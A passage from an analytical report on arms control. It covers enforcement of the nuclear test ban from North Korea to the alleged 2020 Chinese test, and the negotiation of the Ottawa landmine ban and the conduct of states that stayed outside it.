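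Detection probably influences how states test more than whether they want to. North Korea announced every test that the network has identified this century, and American accusations of secret testing concern explosions too small for the network to identify. One would expect this if governments had given up detectable tests but some had continued with tests too small to detect. Floyd credits verification with establishing the norm against testing, but he runs the network, and the five powers had stopped testing before its staff began work in 1997. Countries had already been able to detect each other's large tests with their own instruments, so detection must work together with something else, such as a rival's response or a loss of standing.

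There is some evidence that governments worry about their standing. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that Russia and China both deny testing. When American officials discussed new tests in 2025, the energy secretary reassured the public that there would be no nuclear explosions. During the Cold War, by contrast, governments often announced tests proudly. But secrecy and denial do not prove stigma, since a government might also hide a test to avoid prompting its rivals to test or to keep what it learned to itself.

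Sanctions have the weakest support as an explanation. They did not stop Pakistan from testing in 1998 and repeatedly failed to stop North Korea. They may have discouraged other countries that could have built a weapon but never tried, although such countries have many other reasons to hold back.

### North Korea, 2006–2017

North Korea never signed the treaty, and for eleven years none of these pressures stopped it from testing. It had no earlier test data, so it could not rely on simulation as the United States did. The other nuclear powers had stopped testing but kept their weapons, which North Korea saw as a threat. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test and tightened them after later ones.

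Detection may even have helped North Korea. SWP points out that new nuclear states often test partly to show others that their weapons work. A worldwide network that confirms the explosion makes that demonstration more credible, so the threat of exposure restrains only governments that want to hide a test.

North Korea stopped testing nuclear weapons after September 2017. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* reports that the state news agency described that month's test as a successful test of a hydrogen bomb for an intercontinental missile. The following April, shortly before he met President Donald Trump, Kim Jong Un declared that the country no longer needed nuclear tests. At the end of 2019 he said he no longer felt bound by the halt, but North Korea has not resumed testing.

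North Korea's halt in testing could reflect diplomacy, outside pressure or a finished programme. Diplomacy explains the timing of Kim's announcement but not why the halt outlasted his talks with Trump. Outside pressure has since weakened. Russia is now allied with North Korea and calls its nuclear programme a "closed issue", according to *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026). If sanctions had been holding North Korea back, it might have tested again by now, although China may still be urging restraint in private.

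North Korea seems most likely to have stopped testing because it had learned what it needed. France, China, India and Pakistan also stopped at the end of a test series. If that is why North Korea stopped, the halt is not evidence that the treaty or the stigma against testing eventually restrained it, and the country may resume testing when it has a new warhead.

### Russia leaves and Trump orders tests

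Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. It said it wanted the same legal position as the United States, which had signed but never ratified. This set the treaty back, since it cannot enter into force until 44 particular states, including Russia, have ratified it. But Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations, maintained its testing moratorium and did not announce any tests.

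That year Jill Hruby, who ran the American warhead programme, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let one another observe their subcritical experiments. Visitors would bring radiation detectors to confirm that no forbidden chain reaction had occurred. The Biden administration also invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to its Nevada test site, but Russia and China declined. Such visits would not require the treaty to be in force, so the refusals suggest that missing ratifications are not the only obstacle to inspection.

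At the end of October 2025 Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had ordered the military to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis", and that this would begin immediately. His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Defense Department tests missiles and aircraft, while the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear explosions. Russia had just announced trials of a nuclear-powered missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion.

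Trump's officials gave different accounts of the planned tests. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called resuming testing "very responsible". Two days later, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests covered the other parts of a weapon and were "not nuclear explosions". In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests that released nuclear energy. Under that interpretation, testing on an equal basis could include small American nuclear explosions.

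Under a Clinton-era plan, the United States could carry out a basic test within six to ten months, or a fully instrumented one within two to three years. By September 2026, enough time had passed for a basic test. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said that month that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year, although he believed the White House was still considering it. Russia had also threatened to resume testing.

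Trump justified his order as reciprocity, but it has not yet led to a nuclear explosion by either side. A president can end a moratorium immediately, but preparing a test takes months. That delay may have helped by giving officials time to reinterpret the order and opponents time to organise.

### Did China test in 2020?

DiNanno made his accusation on 6 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired. He said China had set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, had muffled it to hide it from seismic stations, and had prepared for tests equivalent to hundreds of tonnes of TNT. He also repeated an earlier American claim that Russia had carried out small tests. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory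 of the test ban treaty. The United States has the same obligations because, like China, it has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's main test site. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

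Outside experts were more cautious. In a statement the same day, CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the level at which it can identify a nuclear test, and that the data could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, also found a signal from the area. It said the waves were consistent with an explosion but that an earthquake could look similar, especially when most of the evidence came from a single station. Rodgers and Bermudez examined images of the site in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* and found nothing conclusive either way, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

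China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume testing. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued that the CTBTO had detected no event that looked like a nuclear test, according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). The lack of a detection does not clear China, because the CTBTO's monitoring network cannot rule out an explosion too small for it to identify.

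SWP takes the accusation seriously, partly because it thinks the pair of signals indicates a muffled explosion. If China did muffle it, the actual explosion was probably too powerful to be one of the experiments the treaty allows. SWP also notes that China had a motive and has not offered a convincing alternative explanation. But the positions CTBTO gives for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion. This weakens SWP's interpretation but doesn't rule it out, because the positions of such small events are very uncertain.

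The published evidence does not settle the matter. The United States may have secret intelligence that would strengthen its case, and may have good reasons to withhold it. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted soon after the accusation that no other government had confirmed it. If China did test, it chose to do so secretly and on a small scale, which suggests the moratorium limited its testing without stopping it.

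Inspectors could have visited Lop Nur within weeks if the treaty had been in force and enough members had agreed. They might have found radioactive traces or signs of digging. More than five years later, much of that evidence may be gone.

### A detection experiment and talks about visits

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a non-nuclear explosion underground at its Nevada test site. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, used chemical explosives and small amounts of radioactive tracer to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear explosion. NNSA (2026) said the experiment was aimed particularly at the kind of test it accuses China of having conducted. At least in this case, the United States responded to suspected cheating by trying to get better at detecting it.

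The following week CNN reported that American and Chinese officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities. Atwood and Winkie (*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026) describe the Trump administration as pushing for the visits, but a source told CNN that China had raised the idea first (CNA, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026). The officials had discussed American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents and, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's account of the CNN report, test sites (*美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性*, 2026). The talks were informal and had produced no agreement, and Reuters could not confirm them.

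If China did propose the visits, it has become more open to the idea since it turned down the American invitation to Nevada. It still refuses to join nuclear arms reduction talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A visit to a laboratory would reveal little about what happened at Lop Nur in 2020. Regular visits to test sites, with instruments, could make small tests harder to hide and would not have to wait for nine more ratifications.

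States that have never had nuclear weapons have continued to join the treaty. Tonga ratified it in July 2026, and by September 179 states had done so, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). As of early December 2026, no state had openly resumed explosive testing, and the last announced test was still North Korea's in September 2017. The American accusations against China and Russia remained unconfirmed, and Trump had not withdrawn his order.

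## 1992–1999: Banning landmines without the largest military powers

Less than a month after the United Nations General Assembly approved the test-ban treaty, Canada invited governments to negotiate a landmine treaty that no single state could block. The resulting Ottawa Convention entered into force on 1 March 1999 without the United States, Russia or China.

### The weapon and the case for a full ban

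An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. It can injure a farmer as easily as a soldier, and it can stay active for decades after a war. Armies use these mines to slow attackers, guard positions and stop enemy troops from clearing anti-tank mines.

The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reported in 1997 that Mozambique might still have 3 million mines and had removed only 30,000 in five years. At that rate, clearance would have taken 500 years. Figures like these shaped the debate, though the estimate was probably far too high, since Mozambique declared itself free of known minefields in 2015.

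Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. The only treaty rules on mines at the time were in Protocol II of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Those rules forbade indiscriminate use but required only "feasible" precautions, which left much to each commander's judgment. Rutherford (1999), a campaigner who had lost both legs to a mine, argued in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* that a complete ban is easier to negotiate and apply because there is no doubt about what violates it.

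CCW members reviewed the protocol in 1995 and 1996. More than 40 states already wanted a ban, but the CCW works by consensus, and its members included Russia, China, India and Pakistan. The talks ended on 3 May 1996 with tighter limits instead. Every antipersonnel mine had to contain at least eight grams of iron so that ordinary detectors could find it. At least 90 percent of mines laid outside fenced and guarded fields had to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand could still work after 120 days.

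### From Ottawa to Oslo

Canada responded by hosting a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa that October. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall that this surprised the delegates, since only about 50 governments publicly supported a ban. Both writers worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the treaty.

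Austria wrote the treaty drafts, and a core group of mostly middle-sized states steered the talks through meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. At Brussels in June 1997, 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. Only states that had endorsed the declaration could vote at the final conference in Oslo that September, though others could attend as observers. A two-thirds majority could settle any dispute there.

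The conference's South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, never called a vote. According to Rutherford, the possibility of one was enough to discourage governments from proposing exceptions that few others would support. The organisers had given up the assurance that the main users of mines would accept the result, so they no longer had to weaken the text to suit those users. According to the E-International Relations review of Bower's book, more people have since come to think that strong rules with incomplete membership may be the better choice.

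### What the United States asked for

The United States at first preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, the consensus forum where India had blocked the test-ban text, because Russia and China were members. American officials pointed out that many of the conference's members were unlikely to sign the Ottawa treaty, and that these states accounted for at least half of past mine activity. In August 1997 the United States announced that it would take part fully at Oslo, where it brought five linked demands.

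| American request | What it would have done | What the treaty says |
|---|---|---|
| An exception for Korea | Kept mines available against a North Korean invasion | No exception for any region |
| A nine-year delay for some duties | Given American forces longer to phase out mines | Four years to destroy stockpiles |
| A change in the definition | Protected three anti-tank systems that include antipersonnel mines | These antipersonnel mines are banned |
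| Stronger verification | Made cheating by other members easier to find | Fact-finding missions, but no standing inspectorate |
| A right to withdraw in an emergency | Allowed a country under attack to use mines | Six months' notice, extended if the country is then at war |

The dispute over definitions was about anti-handling devices, which explode when somebody tampers with an anti-tank mine. The treaty permits them if they are attached to the mine or placed under it. The United States wanted to add the words "or near", so that separate antipersonnel mines scattered around an anti-tank mine would qualify. One negotiator compared this to painting the word "dog" on a cow (Velin, 1997, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*).

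The American case had some force. A Pentagon spokesman said that a million troops faced the South across the Korean border and that mines would slow an attack until other weapons could stop it (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*). Most modern American mines also destroyed themselves or ran out of battery power. *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* (Groves and Bromund 2010), a Heritage Foundation critique, cites Pentagon tests in which 99.99 percent of about 67,000 such mines self-destructed as designed. Most of the mines injuring farmers in Cambodia and Mozambique were not of this type.

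The other governments refused mainly because they feared that one exception would lead to more. Senator Patrick Leahy, the leading supporter of a ban in Congress, argued that a treaty based on stigmatising a weapon "cannot have different standards for different nations". Delegates also doubted that concessions would achieve much, because China and Russia would not sign even a much weaker text. African states, some of them badly affected by mines, made up about a third of the full participants, enough to deny the American proposals a two-thirds majority.

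The United States dropped its request for a permanent exception for Korea and asked for a nine-year delay instead. It was given an extra day to find support, but its chief delegate, Eric Newsom, reported finding none (RFE/RL 1997). On 17 September President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. The conference had considered a general transition period, but the United States did not think the draft went far enough. A modest compromise might therefore have weakened the treaty without getting its most important holdout to join.

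### What the treaty requires and what it leaves out

Members promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must clear mined land within ten years, although other members can grant extensions. They may keep a small number of mines, which several governments took to mean one or two thousand, to train people in clearance. The treaty allows no reservations, so a government cannot join while exempting itself from an article.

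Before Oslo, the United States had considered asking that the treaty take effect only once most producers and users of mines had ratified, according to the Arms Control Association. That would have let holdouts keep the treaty from taking effect, much as they can with the test-ban treaty. The final text required ratification by any 40 states. A low threshold was reasonable because mines do their damage locally. If Mozambique and its neighbours stop laying them, their people are safer whatever China does, whereas a few large producers of CFCs could have undone everyone else's cuts.

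The treaty has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade clause. Members may not buy or sell mines, but they may trade with outsiders in everything else, and outsiders may trade mines with each other. A government therefore gains no market by joining, and if it stays out, it loses only the members as buyers of mines. Under Barrett's theory, nothing in these terms makes membership more attractive as more states join.

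The treaty offers a modest side payment. Members have a right to seek help with clearance, and those able to help must do so. A delegate speaking for the Organization of American States said that Central American countries were keen to cooperate to get this aid. The aid gave the United States no incentive to join, since it was already paying for mine clearance abroad.

Enforcement is weak even among members. Each must report its stockpiles and minefields every year, and the others can vote to send a fact-finding mission if they suspect a violation. Germany wanted stricter checks, but Mexico initially opposed any verification. The ICRC urged governments not to let the argument delay the ban. According to Rutherford, the organisers kept verification light partly to attract more members and offset the great powers' opposition. Strict checks would also have been difficult because mines are easy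 to make, smuggle and hide. Campaign groups set up their own Landmine Monitor to report on every country, including those outside the treaty.

### Allies who still use mines

One of the treaty's rules affects states outside it more directly. Article 1 forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone, including states that never joined, to do what the treaty prohibits. For example, a member cannot license a foreign company to make mines. On a plain reading, its officers also cannot ask an ally to lay a minefield for them.

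This mattered most in NATO, where the United States would fight beside treaty members. When Canada ratified, it declared that merely taking part in a United Nations operation in which a non-party used mines would not count as assistance. A Canadian battalion could therefore serve in the same force as Americans who were laying mines, as long as it did not help them.

It was harder to settle how the treaty applied to American mines stored in or moved through allied countries. The treaty defines a transfer as involving both the movement of mines across a border and a change in their ownership. The United States could move its own mines across Germany without causing a transfer only if a transfer requires both. Maslen and Herby report that governments disagreed about this and that it affected discussions within NATO. Members must also destroy all stockpiled mines under their "jurisdiction or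 control". At Oslo the United States had sought an exemption for foreign-owned mines on a member's territory, but the conference refused.

The rule can make mines harder to use for a state outside the treaty, even though it places no duty on that state. An American commander might have to plan around allies who could not store, carry or request mines. But this pressure depends on having allies inside the treaty, so it fell much more heavily on the United States than on Russia or China.

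### How stigma was supposed to work

The treaty carried no economic penalty for outsiders, so the organisers relied on stigma. In the best-known account of how they created it, *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price argued that campaigners "grafted" mines onto taboos that people already accepted, such as those against chemical weapons and against attacking civilians. They only had to persuade governments that an existing moral principle also covered landmines.

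Price's second point was that the campaign shifted the burden of proof. Armies had long treated mines as ordinary equipment, and critics had to show why armies should give them up. As the campaign grew, governments that wanted to keep mines had to explain publicly why they needed them. Each government that renounced mines made the others' explanations less convincing, because armies with similar needs were apparently managing without them.

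The negotiations partly support both points. The treaty's preamble bases the ban on the principle that fighters must distinguish between civilians and combatants. According to Velin, the United States and Britain opposed wording that implied mines were indiscriminate by nature, and they lost. But the campaigners didn't get everything they wanted. Austria's first draft called mines "excessively injurious", and governments had the phrase removed because it implied that they had been breaking the law for years.

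By September 1997, supporters of landmines in Washington also had to justify keeping them. Clinton was defending particular mines in a particular place, and he presented his refusal to sign as a duty to protect American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times described the decision as one of the most criticised American military positions since the Vietnam War. This shows that keeping mines had become politically damaging, but not that the damage was enough to change what the armed forces did.

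Supporters also pointed to the 1899 Hague conference's ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. Britain and the United States voted against the ban, yet most states went on to observe it. The same conference also banned shells designed to spread poison gas, but European armies fired them at one another in the First World War. A ban can last without the support of some great powers, but the bullet ban may have lasted because expanding bullets gave armies little advantage.

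Mines were harder to replace. A 1996 report for the ICRC suggested barbed wire, night-vision equipment and charges that a soldier sets off by hand, but acknowledged that none of them could do everything a mine does. Without a full substitute, some armies would lose military capability by giving up mines, and the stigma would have to be strong enough to make them do so anyway.

### The case against treaties without the main users

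Groves and Bromund argue that a ban achieves nothing if it includes only states that have already decided to give up the weapon, an argument similar to the one Downs and colleagues make about shallow treaties. Groves and Bromund think serious arms control has to include the states that own the weapons, even if that means limiting the weapons instead of banning them. They also argue that a treaty with weak checks rewards governments for signing and then cheating, and they list six original signatories, including Angola and Sudan, as having used or probably used mines after signing.

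They wrote in 2010 to dissuade the Obama administration from joining the treaty, but people closer to the negotiations had raised similar doubts. Australia warned that it could become a "permanent partial solution". A senior diplomat told Velin that the text amounted to telling outsiders "to go away" and set a bad precedent because its controls were so loose.

The list of signatories partly supports this objection. Nearly three quarters of the expected signatories had no mine problem of their own, according to the Arms Control Association, and many probably gave up little. But Angola, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique also signed, and they were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. So did Italy, which had been one of the leading producers. Rutherford thinks Axworthy's deadline helped Italian campaigners get a decision their government might otherwise have put off. So at least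 some members had not made up their minds before the process began.

The evidence that Ottawa damaged other arms control is mixed. Sources close to the Canadian government told Velin that it was content for the Conference on Disarmament not to take up mines until the Ottawa text was finished, and Mexico led a group of states that blocked talks there in 1997. Pro-ban governments therefore helped delay talks in the forum that included Russia and China. The delay seems to have done little harm, since diplomats expected the conference to produce at most a ban on transfers. The CCW's new limits still took effect in December 1998, and the United States ratified them the following May.

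### The export moratorium of 1992

The United States had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines five years before the Oslo conference. In October 1992 Congress approved a one-year moratorium sponsored by Leahy and Representative Lane Evans, and President George H. W. Bush signed it three weeks after he signed the halt to nuclear tests. Congress later extended the moratorium, and Clinton made the export ban permanent policy in January 1997.

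The treaty cannot have caused this restraint, and the ICBL was only just starting. A more likely explanation is lobbying within the United States, where a Vietnam veterans' group that helped found the ICBL was working with Leahy. The moratorium also required little sacrifice, because American forces could still buy and lay mines. The moratorium supports Price's view that campaigners could change a great power's policy, but it isn't evidence that a treaty could.

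Rutherford cites Russian and Chinese moratoria on mine exports as signs that the treaty influenced the major powers. But Russia announced its first, partial moratorium in 1994 and China announced its own in April 1996, both before Axworthy issued his invitation. Both governments were then taking part in the CCW process, which may have influenced them more than the treaty did.

An American promise is better evidence of the treaty's influence because it came after the Ottawa process had begun. By early 1999 the United States was saying it would stop using antipersonnel mines by 2006 if it could develop alternatives. Because the Pentagon would judge whether any alternative was good enough, it largely controlled the timing.

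## 1999–2021: What the landmine holdouts did and how much the treaty explains

The United States dropped its goal of giving up antipersonnel mines by 2006, but it hardly used any. By 2021 most other governments outside the Ottawa Convention were not laying them either. Landmine Monitor (2021) confirmed new use by only one government, Myanmar's, between mid-2020 and October 2021. By then 164 states had joined the treaty and 33 had not.

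The count is a minimum, because researchers could not confirm every case. In May 2021, Armenia's acting prime minister said his soldiers had laid mines along parts of the border, but the report lists this only as an allegation. Other states outside the treaty also used mines in earlier years. Syria's army laid them along its borders with Lebanon and Turkey from 2012, according to Landmine Monitor's *Russian Federation*.

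### The record of six holdouts

The table covers the six holdouts with the most powerful militaries. Most entries come from Landmine Monitor's country profiles, which rely heavily on what governments choose to disclose.

| Country | Use, 1999–2021 | Production | Exports | Stockpile | Vote on the yearly UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | One munition, in 2002 | None since 1997 | Halted in 1992 | 3 million | Abstained |
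| China | None known since about 2004 | Only self-destructing types since 1997 | Partial halt from 1996 | Under 5 million | In favour since 2005 |
| Russia | Chechnya and several border areas | Continued | Partial halt from 1994 | 26.5 million in 2004 | Abstained |
| India | Very large, 2001–2002 | Continued | Halted in 1996 | 4–5 million (estimate) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Large, 2001–2002 | Probably continued | Says it stopped in 1992 | 6 million (estimate) | Abstained |
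| South Korea | No new mined areas since 2000 | Last known in 2011 | Halted in 1997 | About 408,000 in 2008 | Abstained |

The resolution asks every state to join the treaty and carry it out. In December 2020 the General Assembly adopted it by 169 votes to none, with 17 abstentions. More than a dozen countries have joined after voting in favour for several years, so for some governments the vote was a step towards membership. China has voted in favour since 2005 without coming any closer to joining.

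States outside the treaty can also send the yearly report on mines that it requires of members. Morocco has often done so, and Azerbaijan, Laos and Mongolia have done so once or twice, but none of the six has. All six do accept the weaker 1996 rules on mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

### The United States

American policy on mines changed with almost every president. In 2004 George W. Bush's administration rejected the treaty but decided that from 2011 American forces could use only mines that destroy and deactivate themselves. In June 2014 Barack Obama's administration promised not to make or buy any more antipersonnel mines and said it hoped to join the treaty eventually. Later that year it ruled out using them outside Korea.

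Donald Trump's administration lifted that geographical limit in January 2020 for mines that destroy themselves. Commanders could use them in major conflicts or other "exceptional circumstances". When reporters asked what those were, a Defense Department official replied that "war is exceptional". Joe Biden's administration had not reviewed the policy by October 2021.

Conduct changed much less than policy did. In 2014 the American government disclosed that since 1991 it had used only "a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002", according to Just Security, an American website on law and security. Bush was president at the time, and his government soon gave up on the treaty. There was also no known use after Trump's decision, as of October 2021. A wish to join the treaty therefore cannot explain why American forces refrained from laying mines.

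The restraint also began too early for the treaty to have caused it. American forces last used mines in quantity in the 1991 Gulf War, six years before governments signed the convention. Just Security, in an article that favours joining the treaty, argues that stigma and the ban on assisting others later helped keep the United States from using mines. Both explanations are plausible, but the article gives no example of a commander who wanted mines and had to do without. In 2014 the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, still called mines "a valuable tool".

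Obama promised not to buy more mines or modify old ones to make them last longer. This promise might eventually have mattered more than his hope of joining the treaty. The Pentagon expected the existing stock to start deteriorating in about ten years and to be useless ten years after that. The policy would therefore have left the country without mines whether or not the Pentagon found an alternative, while Clinton's 2006 target depended on finding one. Trump reversed Obama's policy before the stock had begun to expire.

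For years the United States was also the largest government donor to mine clearance abroad, and the Pentagon said in 2020 that its new policy would not weaken that commitment. The money helped people living among mines and let American officials say they shared the treaty's purpose. But the funding began before the treaty and did not require the armed forces to give up any weapon, so it is poor evidence that the treaty restrained them.

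### China and Russia

China has probably destroyed far fewer mines than the estimates of its stockpile suggest. In 1999 Landmine Monitor estimated that states outside the treaty held about 160 million antipersonnel mines, and by 2021 it estimated that they might hold fewer than 50 million. Most of this apparent fall comes from a new estimate for China. Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2022), a profile of China, explains that the old figure of 110 million came from interviews with officials in 1995 and 1996. In 2014 Chinese representatives said that the country had fewer than five million mines and had destroyed "several hundred thousand" old ones over two decades. That destruction cannot account for a drop of more than 100 million, so the first estimate was probably far too high.

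The same officials said that China had used no new antipersonnel mines in the past decade and that these mines were no longer prominent in its defence planning. Outsiders can't easily check either statement. China fought no war in those years, so it had little occasion to lay mines whatever it thought of the treaty.

China's exports are more informative. China used to be one of the world's largest exporters of antipersonnel mines, but it is not known to have exported any since 1996, even though its moratorium covers only those that fail to meet the CCW's standards. It went on exporting antivehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention does not ban, and some made in 2009 turned up in Libya in 2011. This contrast suggests that China stopped exporting antipersonnel mines because of something specific to them, such as stigma or a loss of customers, rather than a general retreat from selling mines.

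Russia fought in these years and used mines, laying them in Chechnya after 1999 and at times in Dagestan, in Tajikistan and on the Georgian border. It said it needed them to stop weapons, drugs and terrorists, and that it was complying with the CCW rules. But it had used an option in those rules to defer their technical requirements until December 2007.

Russia has also reduced its stockpile. The defence minister said in 2004 that it had fallen from 46 million mines to 26.5 million in four years. At least some of the mines it destroyed later did not meet international requirements, so it may have been clearing out weapons it no longer wanted. In 2021 it displayed a new self-destructing mine, the POM-3, which senses footsteps through the ground. Its designers claimed that it could tell a soldier from a civilian. Russia was using that claim to defend a new mine against the campaigners' main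 objection.

Russian diplomats became less friendly to the treaty. In 2017 they told the General Assembly that they did not rule out joining. In 2020 they said that joining was "not advisable" and called mines an effective way to secure Russia's borders. This shift does not fit the idea that repeated contact with a norm gradually draws governments towards it.

### India and Pakistan

After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan moved their armies to the border and laid mines there. Human Rights Watch's *Recent Landmine Use By India And Pakistan* (2002) called this one of the largest mine-laying operations since states signed the treaty. Landmine Monitor's *India* estimates that India alone laid about two million mines, though other estimates are lower and some include anti-tank mines.

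Both governments had previously said they supported an eventual complete ban, but that did not stop them from laying mines when they thought war was near. One would expect a government that feared for its reputation to hide what it was doing, but India did not try to.

The operation went badly for India's army. Frontline's *Picking mines on the border* (2003) reported that engineers were struggling to recover more than a million mines, mostly from farmland, and that rats had carried thousands of the smaller ones into their burrows. National Herald's *Operation Parakram saw the largest use of anti-personnel mines by any government* quoted an assessment that Indian minefields had obstructed and injured Indian troops in other conflicts. Some patrols were so afraid of the marked safe lanes that they stopped at the edge of the minefield, which made their positions less secure.

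India has not laid mines on that scale since, but it has not faced a comparable crisis with Pakistan either. Mine Action Review's *India Clearing the Mines 2024* (2024) cites reports that the Indian army still uses mines. State factories still make them, and the army reportedly received the first of 700,000 new mines at the end of 2021. Every year India tells the United Nations, in nearly the same words, that cheap and effective alternatives would make it easier to eliminate mines.

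Pakistan, too, describes mines as essential because of its long land borders. Mine Action Review finds little evidence that Pakistan's forces have used them in recent years, apart from unconfirmed reports of use by militias they support. Pakistan promised to make all its old mines detectable by December 2007, according to Dawn's *Pakistan has 5th largest stockpile of landmines*. This was the main CCW requirement for older mines, and it made them easier to clear without requiring Pakistan to give any up.

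Pakistan's government has also faced pressure over mines at home. Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* reports in its profile of Pakistan that about 60,000 people rallied in Peshawar in April 2018 to demand mine clearance along the Afghan border. After the same movement held a sit-in in Islamabad, the government agreed to clear mines and compensate victims. The protesters wanted mines removed from their villages, which a government can do without joining the treaty.

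### South Korea

South Korea says it created no new mined areas after 2000. It already had about a million mines in the ground by its own estimate, many of them along the border with North Korea, so it had less need to lay more. In 2015 mines injured two of its soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone, and an investigation by the American-led United Nations Command blamed North Korea.

South Korea's production tapered off. Landmine Monitor's *Korea, Republic of* records that the arms company Hanwha made about 10,000 self-destructing mines in 2007 and 4,000 in 2011, the last known batch. Hanwha has since worked on a remotely controlled system whose operator identifies a target before attacking it, according to Aju News. The treaty allows weapons that a soldier sets off by command, so South Korea was acquiring a substitute it could still use if it joined.

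South Korea could also rely on the United States. Documents that the Pentagon released in 2013 listed more than 560,000 older American mines in a reserve for Korea. South Korea still says that the "unique security situation" on the peninsula prevents it from joining the treaty.

### Myanmar

Landmine Monitor has documented mine use by Myanmar's army every year since its first report in 1999. After the military seized power in February 2021, soldiers reportedly mined roads, farmland and the ground around their bases and mobile phone towers. A United Nations expert received reports that some of the mines on public roads in Kayah state were apparently meant to keep aid from reaching displaced people.

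Myanmar's army faces little of the pressure that might restrain other holdouts. It is fighting on its own territory, often with small garrisons that protect themselves with mines, and it has no close allies in the treaty that might refuse to fight beside it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2021) noted Myanmar's continuing use while urging the United States to join, but American membership would probably have had little effect on a government that was already ignoring most of the world.

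Even so, the government has not always been open about its use of mines. A deputy defence minister told Myanmar's parliament in 2016 that the army used them, and a defence official repeated this to researchers in 2019. At the United Nations in October 2020, however, Myanmar denied reports that it had laid mines along the border with Bangladesh. Although the army went on laying mines, the denial may reflect some stigma against them. But a government accused by a neighbour has other reasons to deny the accusation.

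### Bower's argument that the ban changed outsiders

Adam Bower makes the most developed case that the treaty influenced states outside it. His 2015 *International Studies Review* article, *Norms without the great powers*, treats the mine ban as a hard case because the strongest military powers had opposed or avoided it. He takes a constructivist approach, studying how shared ideas about proper conduct shape what governments want and do. In his view, a treaty is part of a wider set of laws and expectations that put pressure on outsiders as well as members.

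His 2017 book compares the mine ban with the International Criminal Court, which several great powers also stayed out of. According to the E-International Relations review, he found that the ban had a stronger effect than the court, and that it intrudes less on national sovereignty and depends less on the great powers' resources. He also asked what would have happened if those powers had supported the two treaties, and concluded that going ahead without their support had not, on balance, done harm.

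The holdouts' record supports part of this argument. China praises the treaty's "humanitarian spirit", India says it wants a world without mines, and in 2014 the United States described membership as its goal. None of the six defends antipersonnel mines as ordinary weapons that need no justification. This is what Price's account of the shifting burden of proof predicts.

Bower found that some states outside the treaty tried to narrow the ban, and the CCW rules suit them. Russia cites the rules to defend its use of mines, and India praises them for respecting the needs of countries with long borders. Self-destructing mines let a government accept the objection that mines harm civilians years after they are laid, without giving up mines altogether. The Ottawa Convention bans these mines too, but Trump's 2020 policy relied on the distinction between them and mines that stay active. Aju News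 describes such "smart" mines as a response to the campaign against landmines, but American forces already had some in 1991, so the campaign more likely gave governments a new reason to prefer them.

It is harder to show that the norm changed conduct than to show that governments talk about mines differently, because speeches are public and a decision not to use mines usually leaves no public record. Showing it for the United States would require evidence that mines would have been useful in a particular operation and that concern about legitimacy ruled them out. The American record alone fits Bower's explanation, but also several others.

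### What statistics add

Gleditsch and colleagues used data on about twenty countries that had experienced civil war. Each observation covers one government and one armed group in one year between 2000 and 2009. The data include India and Myanmar but not the other five holdouts. The measure of mine use also includes other improvised explosives, even bombs set off by remote control, so a government could obey the treaty and still count as a user.

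The study models the decision to sign as a game. The government first decides whether to join the Ottawa Convention, and the armed group then decides whether to sign Geneva Call's pledge. If only the group signs, the government gets a second chance to join. In the game, a government that joins first gains reputation, and one that still refuses after its opponent has signed loses twice as much.

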